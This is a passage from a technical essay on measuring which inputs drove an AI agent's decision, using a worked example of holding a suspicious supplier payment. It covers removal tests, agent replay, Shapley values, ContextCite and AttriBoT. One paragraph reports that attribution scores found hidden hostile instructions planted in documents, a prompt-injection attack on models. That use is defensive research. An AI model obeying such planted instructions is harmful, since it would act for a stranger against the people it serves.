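Part of that score is easy to earn, because the software largely enforces the first condition by rejecting any citation to a block the model did not receive and asking for a new answer. A model can meet the second condition by rewriting its reasons while keeping the same decision. The test can also penalise a model that behaves well. For example, if invoice A is removed from the payment folder but E still gives the new account number, the decision to hold should not change.

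The data are synthetic. The main dataset has more than 16 million transactions and 20,000 alerts, generated from a statistical model of a bank's confidential records. Torres and colleagues created the policy documents and case summaries themselves, and they do not name the language models they used. They acknowledge that their gains may not carry over to real alerts, so the procedure is more useful to a bank than the 0.76 figure.

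### Agents that fetch their own records

An agent chooses which records to read as it runs, so removing one input can change which others it fetches. The usual approach, described in the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), is to delete, replace or neutralise one event and rerun the agent from that point. The investigator can instead keep the later lookups exactly as they were logged.

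Suppose an agent starts with email E and invoice A and can query the ledger. The email says that the supplier's bank details have changed, so the agent always runs the query, gets the payment history T, and answers "hold" with probability 0.90. Without E, nothing indicates that the account number on the invoice is new, and the agent queries the ledger in only 20% of runs.

If the investigator deletes E and lets the agent make its own lookups again, the probability of "hold" is 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.26. If the investigator deletes E but replays the recorded query, the agent has A and T, and the probability stays at 0.90. The two tests measure different effects:

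total effect of E = p(hold | original) − p(hold | E removed, later lookups made afresh) = 0.90 − 0.26 = 0.64

direct effect of E = p(hold | original) − p(hold | E removed, later lookups as recorded) = 0.90 − 0.90 = 0

The difference between the total and direct effects, 0.64, is the effect that E had through the ledger query. An auditor working only from the final stored context would find that E had no effect, even though the agent queried the ledger because of the email. The total effect measures what would have changed if the email had never arrived. The direct effect shows whether the final decision still depended on the email once the agent had the ledger rows.

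In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) found many documents that mattered mainly because they affected what the agent did next. One question was which political party Hawaii's sixth governor belonged to. An early passage named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. A model given only this passage and the question could not answer, but the agent needed her name to search for the passage that gave her party.

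For each of 1,000 questions, the researchers deleted each document that the agent had read, one at a time, and reran the rest of the search. This gave 23,322 observations. In 35.7% of them, the document did not help a model that read only that document, but deleting it made the agent's search worse. "Worse" refers to a combined score for the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of steps, so the figure includes cases in which the agent still answered correctly. The figure also comes from a single small model answering questions from Wikipedia. It may not carry over to payments, but the mechanism plausibly does, since an account number in an email can work just as Lingle's name did.

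### Separating an input's effect from the effect of rerunning

Rerunning the later steps also introduces random variation, which a careless comparison will attribute to the wrong step. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) built a tool that can resample an agent's action, force a different one, replace a tool's result, edit the history or swap the model, and then run the agent forward. Shah points out that resampling an early, irrelevant step also resamples every step after it, including the one that decided the outcome, so the irrelevant step appears to have an effect.

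Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, works this out on an artificial run with four steps. The outcome is the average of two results, each 0 or 1, one from a retrieval and one from a later tool call that copies the retrieval 90% of the time. The other two steps do not affect the outcome. In the recorded run, both results were 1, so the outcome was 1. Redrawing the retrieval at random lowers the average outcome to 0.5. Redrawing the irrelevant step before it also gives 0.5, because the retrieval runs again. Both steps therefore seem to have an effect of 0.50.

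Using reruns as the baseline corrects this. *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores a run to a chosen step and continues it five times with a changed action and five times with the original one. The second set serves as a control because it includes the effects of restarting and random sampling. In Mahale's example, the irrelevant step would have an effect of zero, because both sets average 0.5. The retrieval would keep an effect of 0.45, since runs that continue from its original result average 0.95. The investigator should likewise rerun the payment agent from the start both with and without E, rather than compare new runs with the one recorded decision.

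Direct effects have a different weakness, because the replayed steps may no longer make sense after the input is removed. Without E, the payment agent would query the ledger in only 20% of runs, so the direct effect describes something the agent would rarely do. The recorded query might also mention "the change of account", which would reveal part of the deleted email to the model. Mahale recommends reporting how likely the replayed steps are after the change, and treating the split between direct and indirect effects as approximate when that probability is low.

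Some steps can't be rerun because a person took them. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) alters one of the model's earlier replies in a conversation, keeps the user's recorded messages, and regenerates the model's later replies. The results hold only for those messages, and a real user might have answered the altered reply differently. In the payment thread, a colleague's note that "the new details look fine to me" has the same problem, because the colleague would not have written it without E.

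Direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs. A reassuring email might make the model more likely to pay while also prompting the ledger query that leads to a hold. In one of Mahale's numerical examples, a step has a direct effect of −0.10 and an effect of +0.40 through later steps, for a total of +0.30. The share of the effect that runs through later steps would then be 133%, so it is clearer to report the two effects separately.

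All these tests need a safe environment. Before changing anything, *ReplayRCA* repeats every recorded action and confirms that each result matches the log exactly. This works because its test environment always responds the same way, but a live ledger will have changed since the decision. Shah's demonstrations use mock tools. To test payment decisions, a company would similarly need a copy of the mailbox and ledger as they stood at the time, and a payment function that records each request without sending money.

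## Dividing credit among inputs that overlap or depend on one another

In the full payment folder, email E and invoice A each score zero in the removal test, but deleting both lowers "hold" by 0.80. Inputs like these are *redundant*, meaning they carry the same information, so either can replace the other. Payment history T and email E are *complementary*, meaning they affect the answer only in combination.

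Discarding inputs because leave-one-out scores them at zero can remove information the model needs. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, describe three documents, two with the same good content and one that adds nothing. Leave-one-out values all three at about zero, and someone who then discards both good documents loses all of that content. A company that stopped sending E and A to the model to save tokens would make the same mistake, and the model would release the payment.

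### Removing groups of inputs

To find out whether two inputs overlap or depend on each other, an investigator can remove them together and compare the result with the two separate removals:

difference = fall with both removed − (fall with only the first removed + fall with only the second removed)

A positive difference indicates redundancy, because each input compensated when only the other was removed. A negative difference indicates complementarity. Removing either input destroys their joint effect, so adding the separate falls counts that effect twice.

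| Starting context | Removed together | Joint fall in "hold" | Sum of separate falls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, A and T | E and A | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| E, A and T | E and T | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| E and T | E and T | 0.80 | 1.60 | −0.80 |

The middle row is misleading. E and T are complementary, but the difference is zero because A can substitute for E. The complementarity appears only when the investigator starts from a folder without A. Redundancy can be missed in a similar way. If a third document also gave the new account number, removing any two of the three would have no effect, so testing every pair would not reveal the redundancy.

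Testing every combination of inputs would reveal all of these overlaps and dependencies, but the number of combinations doubles with each new input. Ten inputs have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Choosing groups by content is usually more practical. For example, an investigator can search for the new account number and remove all the matching documents at once. These measurements also need more runs than a single removal does, because the difference combines four estimated probabilities. With 100 runs for each probability, and probabilities of 0.90 or 0.10, the standard error of the difference is 0.06.

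### The Shapley value

Often somebody wants one number per document. The usual choice is the *Shapley value*, which is an input's average added effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be supplied. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. Here the players are the inputs, and the value v(S) of a set of inputs S is the outcome measure with only those inputs present, minus the outcome measure with none. In the payment case, v(E) is 0 and v(E and T) is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. For n inputs, the share of input i is:

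share of i = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

|S| is the number of inputs in S, and n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three inputs there are only six orders, so we can skip the fractions and list them.

| Order of arrival | E adds | A adds | T adds |
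|---|---|---|---|
| E, A, T | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| E, T, A | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| A, E, T | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| A, T, E | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| T, E, A | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| T, A, E | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Average | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.533 |

The shares add up to 0.80, the whole effect of the folder. In each order, the document that completes the mismatch gets the credit, and that document is T unless T comes first.

The case for this particular average rests on four conditions, which Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, set out for sources in a search engine:

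- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the full set.
- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every set of the others get equal shares.
- Null input: an input that never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if the value is the sum of two measures, each input's share is the sum of its shares under the two.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Leave-one-out fails the efficiency condition, although its scores for the payment folder, 0, 0 and 0.80, happen to add up correctly. If the invoice had never arrived, E and T would each score 0.80, for a total of 1.60, when the effect is only 0.80. Their Shapley values would be 0.40 each. Additivity is useful when an auditor studies many payments, because a document type's average share across those payments is its share of the average effect.

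A share can also be negative. Dropping a document with a negative share would be wrong for payments, because that document, such as the note of the supplier's phone call, may be the most valuable one in the folder. Ye and Yoganarasimhan suggest that a search platform, by contrast, could drop such a document, since it made the summary worse.

### What a share means

T's share is two thirds of the total because T completes the mismatch in four of the six orders. This does not mean that the payment history was 67% of the reason for the hold. E's share of 0.133 is even harder to interpret, because deleting E lowers "hold" by either 0 or 0.80, depending on which other documents are present.

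An input can receive a positive share of the credit without being necessary. Lei You (2026), in *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems*, demonstrates this with two AI models that always give identical outputs. A system scores 1 whether it uses one model or both. Each model has a Shapley value of 1/2, yet an operator could switch off either one without lowering the score. The paper's argument concerns collections of models, but the same arithmetic applies to two copies of an invoice.

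You's measure for detecting such copies is the part of a model's output that no fixed weighted average of the other models' outputs can match. It is zero for a copy. In a simulation with a strong model, its clone and a niche specialist, the Shapley value gave the clone high credit and the specialist little. You's measure put the clone near zero and ranked the specialist most distinctive. An operator deciding which model to retire would want You's measure, while one dividing a bonus would have reason to prefer the Shapley value.

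Equal shares do not show whether documents are duplicates either. In two more invented folders, each document's share is 0.40. The first folder holds only E and T, both of which the model needs. The second holds two copies of a fraud warning about the supplier, and either copy alone raises "hold" from 0.10 to 0.90. Deleting one document lowers "hold" by 0.80 in the first folder but does not change it in the second.

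Some loss of this kind is unavoidable with any single score per input. Three inputs have seven non-empty combinations, each of which can have a different value, and three scores can't record seven independent numbers. An expansion that Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use to calculate shares makes it possible to see what disappears. It gives every group of inputs a term:

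term of a group = value of the group − sum of the terms of all smaller groups inside it

In the payment case, only three terms are nonzero. E with T has 0.80, A with T has 0.80, and all three together have −0.80, which corrects for E and A supplying the same number. The Shapley value splits each term equally among the group's members, so T gets 0.40 + 0.40 − 0.267 = 0.533, and E and A each get 0.40 − 0.267 = 0.133. The terms show which documents work together and which overlap, but nobody can recover them from the shares.

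### A lost share in a team of agents

Jiang and colleagues also give an example in which leave-one-out leaves some credit unassigned. Three agents answer parts of a medical question, and a judge scores the combined answer against a list of criteria. In one case, the Shapley values were 3, 11 and 0 points, while the leave-one-out scores were 0, 8 and 0, which left six of the 14 points unassigned. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to cooperation between the agents and describe the case as having no redundancy.

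The numbers fit overlap better. Call the agents 1, 2 and 3, and suppose agent 3 adds nothing in any combination. The only scores that then produce these results are 6 for agent 1 alone, 14 for agent 2 alone and 14 for the two together. Agent 2 alone already earns every point that agent 1 could earn. Pure cooperation would have the opposite effect, because removing one partner destroys the whole joint gain. With E and T alone, for example, leave-one-out gives each 0.80 and the Shapley value gives each 0.40. Leave-one-out therefore tends to give too little credit where inputs overlap and too much where they depend on each other, at least by the standard of the Shapley value.

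In a clearer example of overlap from the same paper, three agents all give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Each gets a Shapley value of 4.67 and a leave-one-out score of 0.

### Choosing the units

Before dividing credit, the investigator has to decide what counts as one input. An email thread could be one input or ten messages, and a ledger could be one table or a thousand rows. This choice can greatly change the Shapley values.

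Suppose k separate inputs each give the new account number, and T gives the old one. T completes the mismatch unless it comes first among these k + 1 inputs, so its share is 0.80 × k/(k + 1). Each of the k inputs gets an equal part of the rest, 0.80/(k × (k + 1)). The table applies these formulas to the same documents divided in four ways.

| How the documents are divided | Emails in total | Invoice | Payment history |
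|---|---|---|---|
| Email and invoice as one input, history | 0.400 for both together | (included with emails) | 0.400 |
| Email, invoice, history | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.533 |
| Email, a reply that quotes it, invoice, history | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.600 |
| Ten messages that all repeat the number, invoice, history | 0.061 | 0.006 | 0.733 |

Counting a quoted reply as a separate input halves the invoice's share, although it adds no information. With ten such messages, the thread as a whole goes from getting the same credit as the invoice to getting ten times as much.

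Splitting the ledger has a larger effect. Suppose all 1,000 of its rows show the old account number, and the model needs only one of them. If each row is an input, the ledger's total share drops from 0.533 to 0.0016, and E and A rise to 0.399 each. In a random order, the first item is almost always a ledger row, so the first of E or A to arrive nearly always completes the mismatch and gets the credit. If the model instead needed a total over all 1,000 rows along with either E or A, the ledger would get almost the entire 0.80, because the last row to arrive would nearly always complete the set.

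One remedy is a version of the Shapley value that the game theorist Guillermo Owen published in 1977 for players who belong to groups set in advance. It shuffles the groups and then the members within each group, so a group's total stays the same however many members it has. The ten messages would share 0.133, and the invoice would keep its own 0.133.

Someone still has to choose the groups, and origin is probably a better guide than file type. If the invoice was attached to the email, both documents came from the same sender, who may be a fraudster. The fact that they give the same bank account then confirms nothing, so it makes sense to treat them as one input. If the invoice came through the supplier's usual billing portal, it is a separate source. It is best to record the grouping before running the tests, so that an investigator can't choose the one that gives the preferred answer.

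### Cluster Shapley

Measuring the value of every set takes a lot of computation, and two recent methods reduce the amount by making assumptions about how documents contribute. Both come from work on paying writers and publishers whose material appears in AI-generated answers.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan group similar documents and value each group as a single unit. Their method, Cluster Shapley, has four steps:

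1. Turn each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning.
2. Group documents so that no two in a group are further apart than a chosen distance.
3. Join the documents in each group and calculate the Shapley values of the groups.
4. Divide each group's value equally among its members.

Eight separate documents have 255 non-empty combinations, and each combination requires a new summary. If the documents form four groups, there are only 15 combinations. Smaller groups give more accurate results but require more summaries, and the distance chosen for grouping controls this trade-off.

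The test used Amazon reviews of 24 products, with two questions per product. For each question, the software retrieved the eight most relevant reviews, and the language model GPT-4o wrote a summary from them. GPT-4o also scored each summary from 0 to 10 for how well it covered the relevant information. Scores varied between runs, so the researchers averaged four scores for each summary. Cluster Shapley reached a given accuracy with significantly fewer evaluations than three standard approximations, which treat documents as unrelated.

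Simple rules approximated the exact Shapley values poorly. Splitting the value equally among the reviews gave an average error of more than 150%, and splitting it by each review's relevance to the question gave one of more than 30%. An example about the quality of a wireless game controller helps to explain the larger error. The exact values ranged from 1.83, for a review that compared the controller with other versions, to 0.17, for one that mostly discussed shipping and gifts. The values add up to 9.0, so an equal split gives each review about 1.1, more than six times the lowest exact value. Because the errors are percentages of the exact values, low-value reviews like that one can raise the average a lot.

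The method itself makes no assumption about the value of a set of documents, because it measures the value of each set of groups by running the model. Its assumption comes in the last step, where similar documents get equal credit. Ye and Yoganarasimhan prove a limit on the resulting error:

error for document i ≤ grouping error for i + (calculation error for the groups / number of documents in i's group)

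If the group values are exact, the calculation error is zero and the gap that remains is the grouping error. In the payment case, grouping E and A gives T a share of 0.40 and the other two 0.20 each, so the grouping error is 0.133 for T and 0.067 each for E and A. E and A are true duplicates, and an auditor might prefer the grouped shares for the reasons of origin given above.

Documents that look alike but differ in one decisive detail are a bigger problem. Suppose the folder held the supplier's previous invoice in place of T. The old and new invoices might match in everything except the date, amount and account number, so the software would probably group them. Together they contain both account numbers, which is enough to raise "hold" to 0.90 without the email. Cluster Shapley would give each invoice 0.40 and the email nothing, whereas the exact shares are 0.533 for the old invoice and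 0.133 each for the new one and the email. Product reviews rarely depend on a few digits, so good results on Amazon reviews may not carry over to fraud checks.

### MaxShapley

The method that Patel and colleagues propose avoids rerunning the model on different sets altogether. A language model breaks the finished answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is then:

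value of a set = sum over key points of (weight of the point × highest support score that any source in the set gives it)

Each point thus depends only on the strongest source present, which makes exact Shapley values easy to calculate. If one source supports a point at 1.0 and another at 0.6, they share the first 0.6 equally and the stronger source gets the remaining 0.4. Its total credit is 0.7, and the weaker source's is 0.3.

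The researchers tested MaxShapley on 295 questions from three public datasets, with six candidate sources per question. Two people had labelled the relevant sources. Each method's score was the number of sources that appeared both in those labels and among its top-ranked sources, divided by the number that appeared in either. On one dataset, *MuSiQUE*, and with the small model GPT-4.1 nano, MaxShapley scored 0.88 out of 1. It used 5.4% of the tokens that the full Shapley calculation needed, while KernelSHAP, a standard approximation, needed 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality. MaxShapley's ranking of sources agreed strongly with the full calculation on two datasets and moderately on the third.

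The full calculation is itself an unstable reference, because a language model has to grade a new answer for every set of sources. In one example, two answers that people would read as equivalent received average grades of 0.3 and 1.0. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that human relevance labels measure something related to a source's contribution but distinct from it.

A more basic limitation for payment decisions is that MaxShapley measures how well documents support an existing answer, which makes it a form of corroborative attribution. It also can't represent complementary documents within one key point. For example, no document alone supports the point "the account number differs from the one used before", so a strict scorer would give all three zero, leaving no credit to divide. If the language model instead wrote two points of equal weight, one about the new number and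 one about the old, E and A would get 25% each and T 50%. The result would therefore depend on how the language model phrased the key points.

The rule that only the best source counts also gives no extra value when a second source confirms the first. Patel and colleagues describe a variant in which t equally good sources for a point are worth 1 + λ(t − 1), with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5, two sources are worth 1.5 in total and get 0.75 each. Patel and colleagues warn that this can mislead when the sources are copies or light rewrites of the same material. An invoice attached to a suspicious email raises the same problem.

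### Naming sets of inputs instead of percentages

Philosophers call an effect *overdetermined* when each of several causes was enough to produce it. The standard example is two marksmen who hit the victim at the same moment. The simplest test for a cause is whether the effect would have happened without it. By that test, neither marksman caused the death, because the other's shot would have killed the victim anyway. The removal test likewise gives no credit to E or A, because removing only one of them leaves the decision unchanged.

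J. L. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, proposed that what we call a cause is often a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient, even though another set could also have been sufficient. E fits this description because E and T together are enough for "hold", T alone is not, and A and T would also have been enough. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, quantified a related idea. They find the smallest number k of other changes that would make the outcome depend on a given factor, and set that factor's degree of responsibility at 1/(k + 1). T scores 1, since "hold" already depends on it. E and A each score 1/2, because "hold" would depend on either one only if the other were removed. The scores add up to 2, so they can't serve as percentages.

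An investigator can also report the sets themselves. With a cutoff of 0.50, the smallest sets that produce "hold" are E with T and A with T, and the smallest sets whose removal prevents it are T alone and E with A. In other words, the model held the payment because it had the payment history and at least one of the email and the invoice. This is more useful than credit shares of 67%, 17% and 17% because the reviewer can see that a faulty ledger query would have changed the decision and a lost email would not.

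Finding the sets reliably still requires removing inputs. Jiang and colleagues have a language model read the record of a single run and work out which agents were sufficient for each scored item. Over 50 medical cases, the resulting shares had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the exact Shapley values, compared with 0.58 for leave-one-out. But one of the method's recurring errors was to miss alternatives. In one case, two agents both identified leishmaniasis, a skin infection, and the method credited only one of them. A model that reads the payment record could similarly name E and overlook A.

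The usual argument for scores is that people often need a ranking. A platform that pays publishers has to divide a sum of money, and it can't work out each publisher's share from a list of sufficient sets. A reviewer with forty documents and five minutes needs to know which to open first. Lists of sets can also become unmanageable. If ten messages and an invoice all give the new number, and 1,000 ledger rows each give the old one, there are 11,000 sufficient pairs. There are only two minimal sets whose removal prevents the hold (all the ledger rows, or the ten messages with the invoice), so these are usually better to report. The cutoff also discards information about the size of each effect, as counting only flips does.

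For payments, it makes sense to report the necessary sets as the explanation and use shares only to decide the reading order. Shares are a poor guide to which parts of a system need protection. In one workflow that Jiang and colleagues built, the last agent only merged and formatted the others' work, so its share was very low, but the whole system's score fell sharply when they disrupted it.

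## Estimating the effect of removal when there are many inputs

Three documents are easy to test one at a time, but a real payment folder can be much larger. Suppose it holds 12 emails, 5 attachments and 300 transaction rows, and the investigator treats each row as a separate input, giving n = 317 inputs. Removing each input on its own takes n + 1 = 318 runs, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ, or about 2.7 × 10⁹⁵.

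At ten seconds a run, the 318 runs take 53 minutes. If the interface returns only text and the investigator uses 100 runs to estimate each probability, the total rises to 88 hours. Treating the whole ledger as one input cuts the folder to 18 inputs and 19 runs, but there are still 262,144 possible combinations of inputs. Faster methods need fewer runs because they make assumptions about how the inputs affect the answer, and several of those assumptions don't hold in the payment case.

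### Random removals and a linear fit

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2024, deletes many inputs at once and works out afterwards which ones mattered. It has six steps:

1. Choose at random which inputs to keep, giving each a 50% chance.
2. Delete the rest, append the model's original reply, and record the probability p that the model assigns to that reply.
3. Convert p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
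4. Repeat the first three steps with a new random choice each time. The researchers tried between 32 and 256 repeats.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from the inputs that were present.
6. Read each input's weight in the formula as its score.

The formula in step 5 is:

predicted log-odds = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is 1 if the first input was present and 0 if it was removed, w₁ is its weight, and b (the intercept) is the prediction with no inputs. Converting the probability to log-odds is useful because a linear formula can produce any number, and log-odds can be any number, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. A long reply has a tiny probability, so its log-odds are almost the same as its log-probability.

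The fit uses LASSO, which chooses the weights that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on the total size of the weights. The penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful inputs to exactly zero. In one example, Llama-3-8B, a small open model, answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. ContextCite used 32 random removals, while removing one sentence at a time would have taken 99 runs. Normally, 32 results can't determine 98 weights, because infinitely many sets of weights would fit them, but they can be enough if nearly all the weights are zero. In this example, two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and removing both changed the log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects, so the linear formula worked well.

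If an investigator can only count decisions, and all 20 runs on a shortened context end in "hold", the estimated log-odds are infinite. A common remedy is to add half a run to each count, which gives log(20.5 / 0.5), or about 3.7.

### What the linear fit misses in the payment case

The payment case has only eight combinations, so we can fit the formula to all of them without a penalty. The log-odds are 2.20 when the probability of "hold" is 0.90, and −2.20 when it is 0.10. The payment history T gets a weight of 3.30, email E and invoice A get 1.10 each, and the intercept is −3.30.

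| Inputs delivered | True probability of "hold" | Probability from the linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| T | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| E and A | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| E and T | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| A and T | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| E, A and T | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Each weight here is the average change in log-odds from adding that input, taken over every combination of the other two. Adding T raises the log-odds by 4.39 in three combinations out of four, which averages 3.30. Adding E raises them by 4.39 in only one, when T is present and A is not, which averages 1.10. (Game theorists call this kind of average the Banzhaf value. Unlike the Shapley value, it counts every combination equally.)

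The fit improves on single removals in that E and A no longer score zero, because some of the combinations leave out one of them and keep the other. But its prediction for T alone is badly wrong, because the formula gives T the same effect everywhere, although T matters only alongside E or A. With only the payment history, the fit predicts an even chance that the model would release the payment, when in fact the model would almost certainly have released it. Extra terms for combinations of inputs would fix this, but 317 inputs form 50,086 pairs, and the payment case also needs a term for all three documents.

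Random removals also fail when the same information appears many times. Suppose all 300 ledger rows show the old account number. The chance that a random removal deletes them all is 1 in 2³⁰⁰, so the model has the old number in practically every run and no row gets any weight. Single removals also give each row zero weight. If the investigator treats the ledger as one input, random removals delete it in about half the runs, which reveals its effect. With 18 inputs, 32 random removals take more runs than the 19 needed for single removals, but they can reveal overlaps that single removals miss.

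### Two measures of quality

To compare attribution methods, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove inputs and check whether the scores predicted what happened. Their first measure, the *top-k log-probability drop*, deletes the k inputs with the highest scores:

top-k drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the k highest-scoring inputs, Q)

A bigger drop means the method found inputs that mattered more to the reply. In the payment case, T ranks first, so the drop for k = 1 is its leave-one-out effect of 2.20. When k is 1, no method can beat exact leave-one-out scores, which rank inputs by this drop. For larger k, another method can produce a bigger drop by identifying redundant inputs.

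The second measure, the *linear datamodeling score*, tests whether the scores also predict the effect of random removals. For each removal, the researchers add up the scores of the remaining inputs. They then calculate the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the reply. A value of 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

Over the eight payment combinations, the weights from the linear fit score 0.86 and the leave-one-out scores get 0.77. The linear weights rank all three combinations that lead to a hold above all five that don't, and score below 1 only because many of the true probabilities are equal. The measure depends only on order, so the mistaken prediction of 0.50 for T alone doesn't lower their score. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the predicted probabilities are close to the true ones.

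The 2024 tests used two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two containing questions and one containing news articles to summarise. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and text similarity. How much computation it saved over leave-one-out depended on the length of the context. The Wikipedia articles in one dataset averaged 166 sentences, so ContextCite needed far less computation. The news articles averaged 32 sentences, so the two methods would have needed about the same amount.

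Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to find hostile instructions hidden in documents, a realistic danger when a model reads emails from strangers. In 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, the hidden instruction was the highest-scoring input. In 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini, it ranked first 90% of the time and in the top three every time. One instruction that did not rank first changed the reply only slightly, by making the model mention the wrong kind of pool in a summary of a player's career. An instruction that turned a hold into a release would have a much larger effect, so it should be easier to find.

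### Making single removals cheaper

Liu and colleagues keep the leave-one-out effect as the target and reduce the cost of computing it. Their system, AttriBoT, combines several savings.

The first reuses computation. A model processes tokens from left to right, and its internal results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the investigator deletes the 200th of 317 inputs, the results for the first 199 don't change, so the software can store them and recompute only what follows the deleted input. In theory, this halves the work on average across all the inputs.

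A hierarchical search reduces the number of runs. It first deletes whole groups, such as paragraphs, and then tests single sentences only within the groups whose deletion had the largest effects. In the payment folder, an investigator could split the ledger into ten blocks of 30 rows, which makes 27 groups with the emails and attachments. The first round takes 28 runs. If two emails and one block are kept, the second round has 32 inputs and takes 33 runs on a much shorter context. The total is 61 runs instead of 318.

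The last way to reduce computation is to use a smaller model from the same family. The large model writes the reply, and the small one only calculates how probable that reply is with each input removed, so it doesn't have to be able to write the reply itself. The small model can also make a first selection of inputs for the large model to test.

| Saving | Speed compared with exact single removals | Evidence of accuracy |
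|---|---|---|
| Reused computation | about 1.6 times faster | nearly identical results, apart from rounding |
| Hierarchical search | depends on group size and how many groups survive | correlation of 0.97 between a paragraph's effect and the sum of its sentences' effects |
| 8-billion-parameter stand-in for a 70-billion one | about 9 times faster in theory | correlation of 0.94 with the large model's effects |
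| 1-billion-parameter stand-in | about 70 times faster in theory | correlation of 0.88 |
| Savings combined | more than 300 times faster | 10% lower agreement with human labels than exact removals |

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough guide to its size. The correlations come from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. At its fastest, AttriBoT took about a thirtieth of the time the large model needed to write its reply.

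The 10% figure measures agreement with passages that people had marked as important, which is closer to corroborative attribution than to the effect of removal. The correlations for the stand-ins are better evidence about removal. Liu and colleagues also found that accuracy fell somewhat when the stand-in came from a different family, which matters to a company that rents a model and has no access to a smaller one from the same family. For a payment, the stand-in also has to detect what the large model detected. If it misses the mismatch between two account numbers, it will show no effect from removing T.

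The hierarchical search can fail even with the original model. It relies on a group's effect being roughly the sum of its members' effects, which does not hold for redundant inputs. If each document in the payment case is a group, E and A both score zero in the first round, so a search that keeps only the highest-scoring group discards both and retains T. Running the model on the shortened context before the second round takes little compute and would catch this error. Here "hold" would fall from 0.90 to 0.10, showing the investigator that the search had discarded something the decision depended on.

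### A guarantee that does not depend on the number of inputs

ContextCite and AttriBoT work well on the datasets used to test them, but neither guarantees the accuracy of its estimates. Liaw and colleagues prove that, under one assumption about the model, an algorithm can estimate all n leave-one-out effects to a chosen accuracy, and the number of evaluations it needs doesn't grow with n.

The algorithm gives each input a dial that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed). Turning the dial up makes the model take less information from that input. The outcome measure varies continuously with the n dial settings, and a Taylor series can approximate it. The series starts with the value when every dial is at 0, then adds a slope term for each dial, then terms for pairs of dial settings, triples, and so on.

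Backpropagation, the procedure that developers use to train models, calculates all n slopes with a small multiple of the computation needed for one run. The higher terms are harder to calculate because there are n² coefficients for pairs and n³ for triples, so the algorithm avoids calculating them one by one. It picks a random direction in which to turn all the dials at once, measures how the slopes change along it, and combines the results from many random directions into an estimate for each input. This compressed measurement is called sketching. Where the predicted error is large, the algorithm removes the input and runs the model to measure the effect directly.

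The assumption, called *stability*, limits the size of the higher terms:

size of the terms of order r ≤ α(B) / Bʳ, for every positive B and every r from 1 upwards

The size of the terms of a given order is the square root of the sum of their squared coefficients, and α(B) is a limit that must not grow with the number of inputs. With B = 4, for example, the size of the third-order terms can be at most α(4)/64. This means the output has to change smoothly as inputs are gradually removed, and interactions have to shrink quickly as they involve more inputs.

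If the model is stable, the algorithm has a 99% chance of keeping every error within a fixed multiple of ε, and the number of evaluations is at most a constant times:

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

Beyond a certain size, then, a folder can grow without needing more evaluations, and for small folders the algorithm never needs more than about n. Greater accuracy requires many more evaluations, since cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the formula's value by about 14. The paper also proves that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor. But a company can't use the formula to work out how long its own folder would take, because the formula leaves that constant unspecified and each evaluation involves more computation than an ordinary run.

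The paper's experiment is very small. Liaw and colleagues gave a one-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.2-1B, a single prompt with 12 short passages and asked what colour a certain coating turns when heated. Only the seventh passage contained the answer. They measured that passage's effect directly and used sketching for the other eleven. The higher terms shrank over the four orders they measured, as stability requires, but they kept the seventh passage in the prompt throughout this check. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and say that testing all 12 passages directly might have been faster.

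Nobody yet knows whether larger models are stable when they make decisions like the one in the payment case. A model might not be stable if it switches sharply from "release" to "hold" as soon as it can compare two account numbers. Even perfect estimates of the leave-one-out effects would be zero for E and A.

### Attention and gradient scores

Other methods use numbers from inside the model instead of removing inputs. When a model processes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, and these *attention* weights set how much information it takes from each. Every layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. A simple attention score for an input averages the weights over all heads and layers, then adds them up over the input's tokens.

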